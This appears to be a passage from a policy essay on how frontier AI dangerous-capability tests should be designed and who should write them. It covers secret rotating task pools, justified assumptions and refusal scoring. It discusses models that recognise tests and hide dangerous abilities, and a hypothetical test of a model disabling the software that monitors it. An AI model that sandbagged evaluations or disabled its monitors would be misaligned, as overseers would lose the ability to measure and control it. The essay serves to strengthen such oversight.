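Governments could also keep a large pool of secret tasks and draw a different set for each release. If the pool held 300 tasks and each model were tested on 60 chosen at random, a provider that had learned 60 of the 300 would know, on average, 12 of the tasks used to test its model. If every release were tested on the same 60 tasks, a provider that had learned those 60 would know the whole test.

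A paper discussed by AI Evaluation Digest uses game theory to argue that random, private benchmarks push companies to improve their models broadly instead of preparing for one test. The paper is about ordinary benchmarks, on which companies want high scores. Providers want low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, but the same logic may hold. A provider that can't predict the tasks can't train its model to fail those tasks in particular, so it would have to reduce the dangerous ability more generally or train the model to recognise tests and hide the ability. Because the model could be hiding the ability, evaluators would still need deep access to it even if the tests were rotated.

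Changing the tasks makes results harder to compare over time, a trade-off that Reuel and colleagues also describe. A testing institute could repeat perhaps 10 of the 60 tasks in each new set to check whether it was harder than the last. It would also have to continually add harder tasks, since keeping tasks private does little to stop them becoming too easy as models improve.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a way to run common tests without government involvement. Companies would give their private tests to an outside organisation, which would run each test on every participating company's models and publish only the results. Anthropic's tests of misaligned agents, for example, could show how OpenAI's models compare without OpenAI seeing the tasks. Until such organisations exist, the companies could agree on how to run public benchmarks and sign a joint report. Both ideas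 would improve comparability at low cost, but they depend on companies volunteering, and a company that expected to look bad could stay out.

### Declare and justify

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would let the provider choose the tests but require it to defend the assumptions behind that choice. An evaluation that finds no danger is reassuring only if the evaluators considered every relevant way of causing harm, a model that fails their tasks would also fail at the corresponding real-world tasks, and they brought out the model's full ability. The provider would have to publish these assumptions, where that is safe, and outside experts would review its reasons for believing them.

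The regulator could halt development, or certain releases, if a system was too likely to be dangerous or if the provider could not justify its assumptions. A provider would therefore gain nothing from an easy test that it could not defend. Evaluator A would have to declare its assumption that attackers could use no more than 10 million tokens per attempt. Reviewers who knew that no model had completed AISI's range with fewer than 30 million tokens would probably reject that assumption, and A's low score would no longer support a release.

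The Code also calls for providers to explain why a model's risks are acceptable, but the provider makes the final judgment and the public may see only a summary. Under the 2024 proposal, a weak justification would itself be grounds for stopping.

The proposal is strict, perhaps too strict to apply. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions may be defensible for misuse, because evaluators can compare themselves with human attackers. For AI systems that act on their own, they see no current way to justify the assumption of full elicitation, because evaluators would have to find the limit of the model's ability, which the model might be hiding. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Taken literally, this condition could stop most frontier development today. A regulator unwilling to stop it would have to decide how much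 doubt to tolerate, which would again mean setting a threshold.

They also want providers to justify their forecasts of future models, including the assumption that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. If the warning sign is a 10-hour task and the danger begins at 40 hours, the gap is two doublings in task length, or only about seven months at the current pace in METR's figures.

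A public body that wrote a common suite would rely on similar assumptions. It could state and justify them too, so that providers and researchers who thought a compulsory test was wrong would have something specific to challenge.

### A public list of providers' choices

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes a lighter duty. The AI Office would publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which a provider must make a judgment that science can't settle. The taxonomy could follow the stages already in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and why. The Office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare providers and ask those that regularly differed from the rest to explain why.

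One of her examples is how to score refusals. When OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 40, it scores 40% when refusals count as failures, 67% when they are left out, and 80% under OpenAI's rule. Claude Fable 5, which got 0% on a set of hacking challenges because it refused them all, would have got 100% under that rule.

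OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, because it errs towards overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing it. OpenAI disclosed the rule, but a reader has to find it in a long system card and realise that another company may have chosen differently. A standard entry headed "How do you score refusals?" would make both much easier.

The taxonomy would do little to stop a provider willing to defend a lenient choice in public. Someone would also have to maintain it, and companies might shift to using their discretion in steps it doesn't mention. But the Office could produce a first version from public documents without waiting for providers, and the answers would show which choices vary enough to be worth fixing in a common test. Martino Lena suggests including the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code.

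### Who should write which test

These designs don't have to apply equally to every risk. Thurnherr and colleagues, in work from a research group at Oxford's Martin School, propose deciding test by test who should develop it. A government would first identify who is able to develop the test, based on the expertise, money and model access required and whether the test involves classified information. Among those candidates, it would then consider who would be fastest and who is independent enough given the size of the danger. If the best-placed developer has a conflict of interest, it matters whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

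They apply this to two biological-weapons tests and reach a different answer for each. The first test checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, and evaluators can attack the model with almost complete access to it. Because the test might require classified information and the public would bear the harm from a mistake, they conclude that government institutes should write it themselves. The second is an uplift study that uses only unclassified information. It requires biologists but little access to the model, unless the provider plans to release the weights. For this test, they recommend that governments pay several outside organisations to develop studies, and perhaps also require companies to develop some that others can check.

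They expect the uplift study to be fairly cheap, but the Frontier Model Forum considers such studies too expensive to run on every model. Both could be right, because designing a study costs much less than recruiting people and running a laboratory for weeks. Several governments could share one study design as part of a common suite and use it only for models much more advanced than those already studied.

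Thurnherr and colleagues do not work through a test for loss of control, so the last column of the table applies their criteria to a hypothetical one. This test would check whether a model used inside a company would disable the software that monitors it if that software got in the way of its work.

| Criterion | Instructions for an advanced weapon | Uplift study with public information | Disabling a monitor |
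|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Weapons biology | Biology and study design | Model behaviour and the company's own systems |
| Classified information | Possibly | Probably none | Probably none |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Little, unless the weights will be public | Extensive, including its internal workings |
| Harm to the public if the test fails | Very large | Very large | Possibly very large |
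| Established methods | Few | Some | Few |
| Best developer | Government institute | Several funded outside organisations | Outside evaluators working inside the company |

The provider knows its monitoring system best and could write the test fastest. But it has a strong interest in the result, and a public body would struggle to notice a bad test, because a model that never touches the monitor could be harmless or could have recognised the test. By these criteria, the provider should supply access, engineers and realistic tasks, while embedded evaluators or a testing institute design the test. They could check it on a model deliberately trained to disable monitors. If the test missed that model, a pass would be weak evidence that any other model was harmless.

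A single fixed version of the test would suit this risk badly, since each company uses different tools and gives its models different permissions. Governments could instead standardize the procedure by specifying who gets access, for how long, and which planted fault the test has to catch. For the weapons test, by contrast, an institute could use the same secret tasks on every provider's model, because the biology is the same for every company.

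Relying on one institute for that test would be risky. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public body can lose its funding and become a "single point of failure". In 2026 the American centre lost its permanent leadership, and AISI nearly lost its access to American models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies could develop and run the most critical evaluations for the others. Given the events of 2026, at least two such institutes should be able to run the weapons test.
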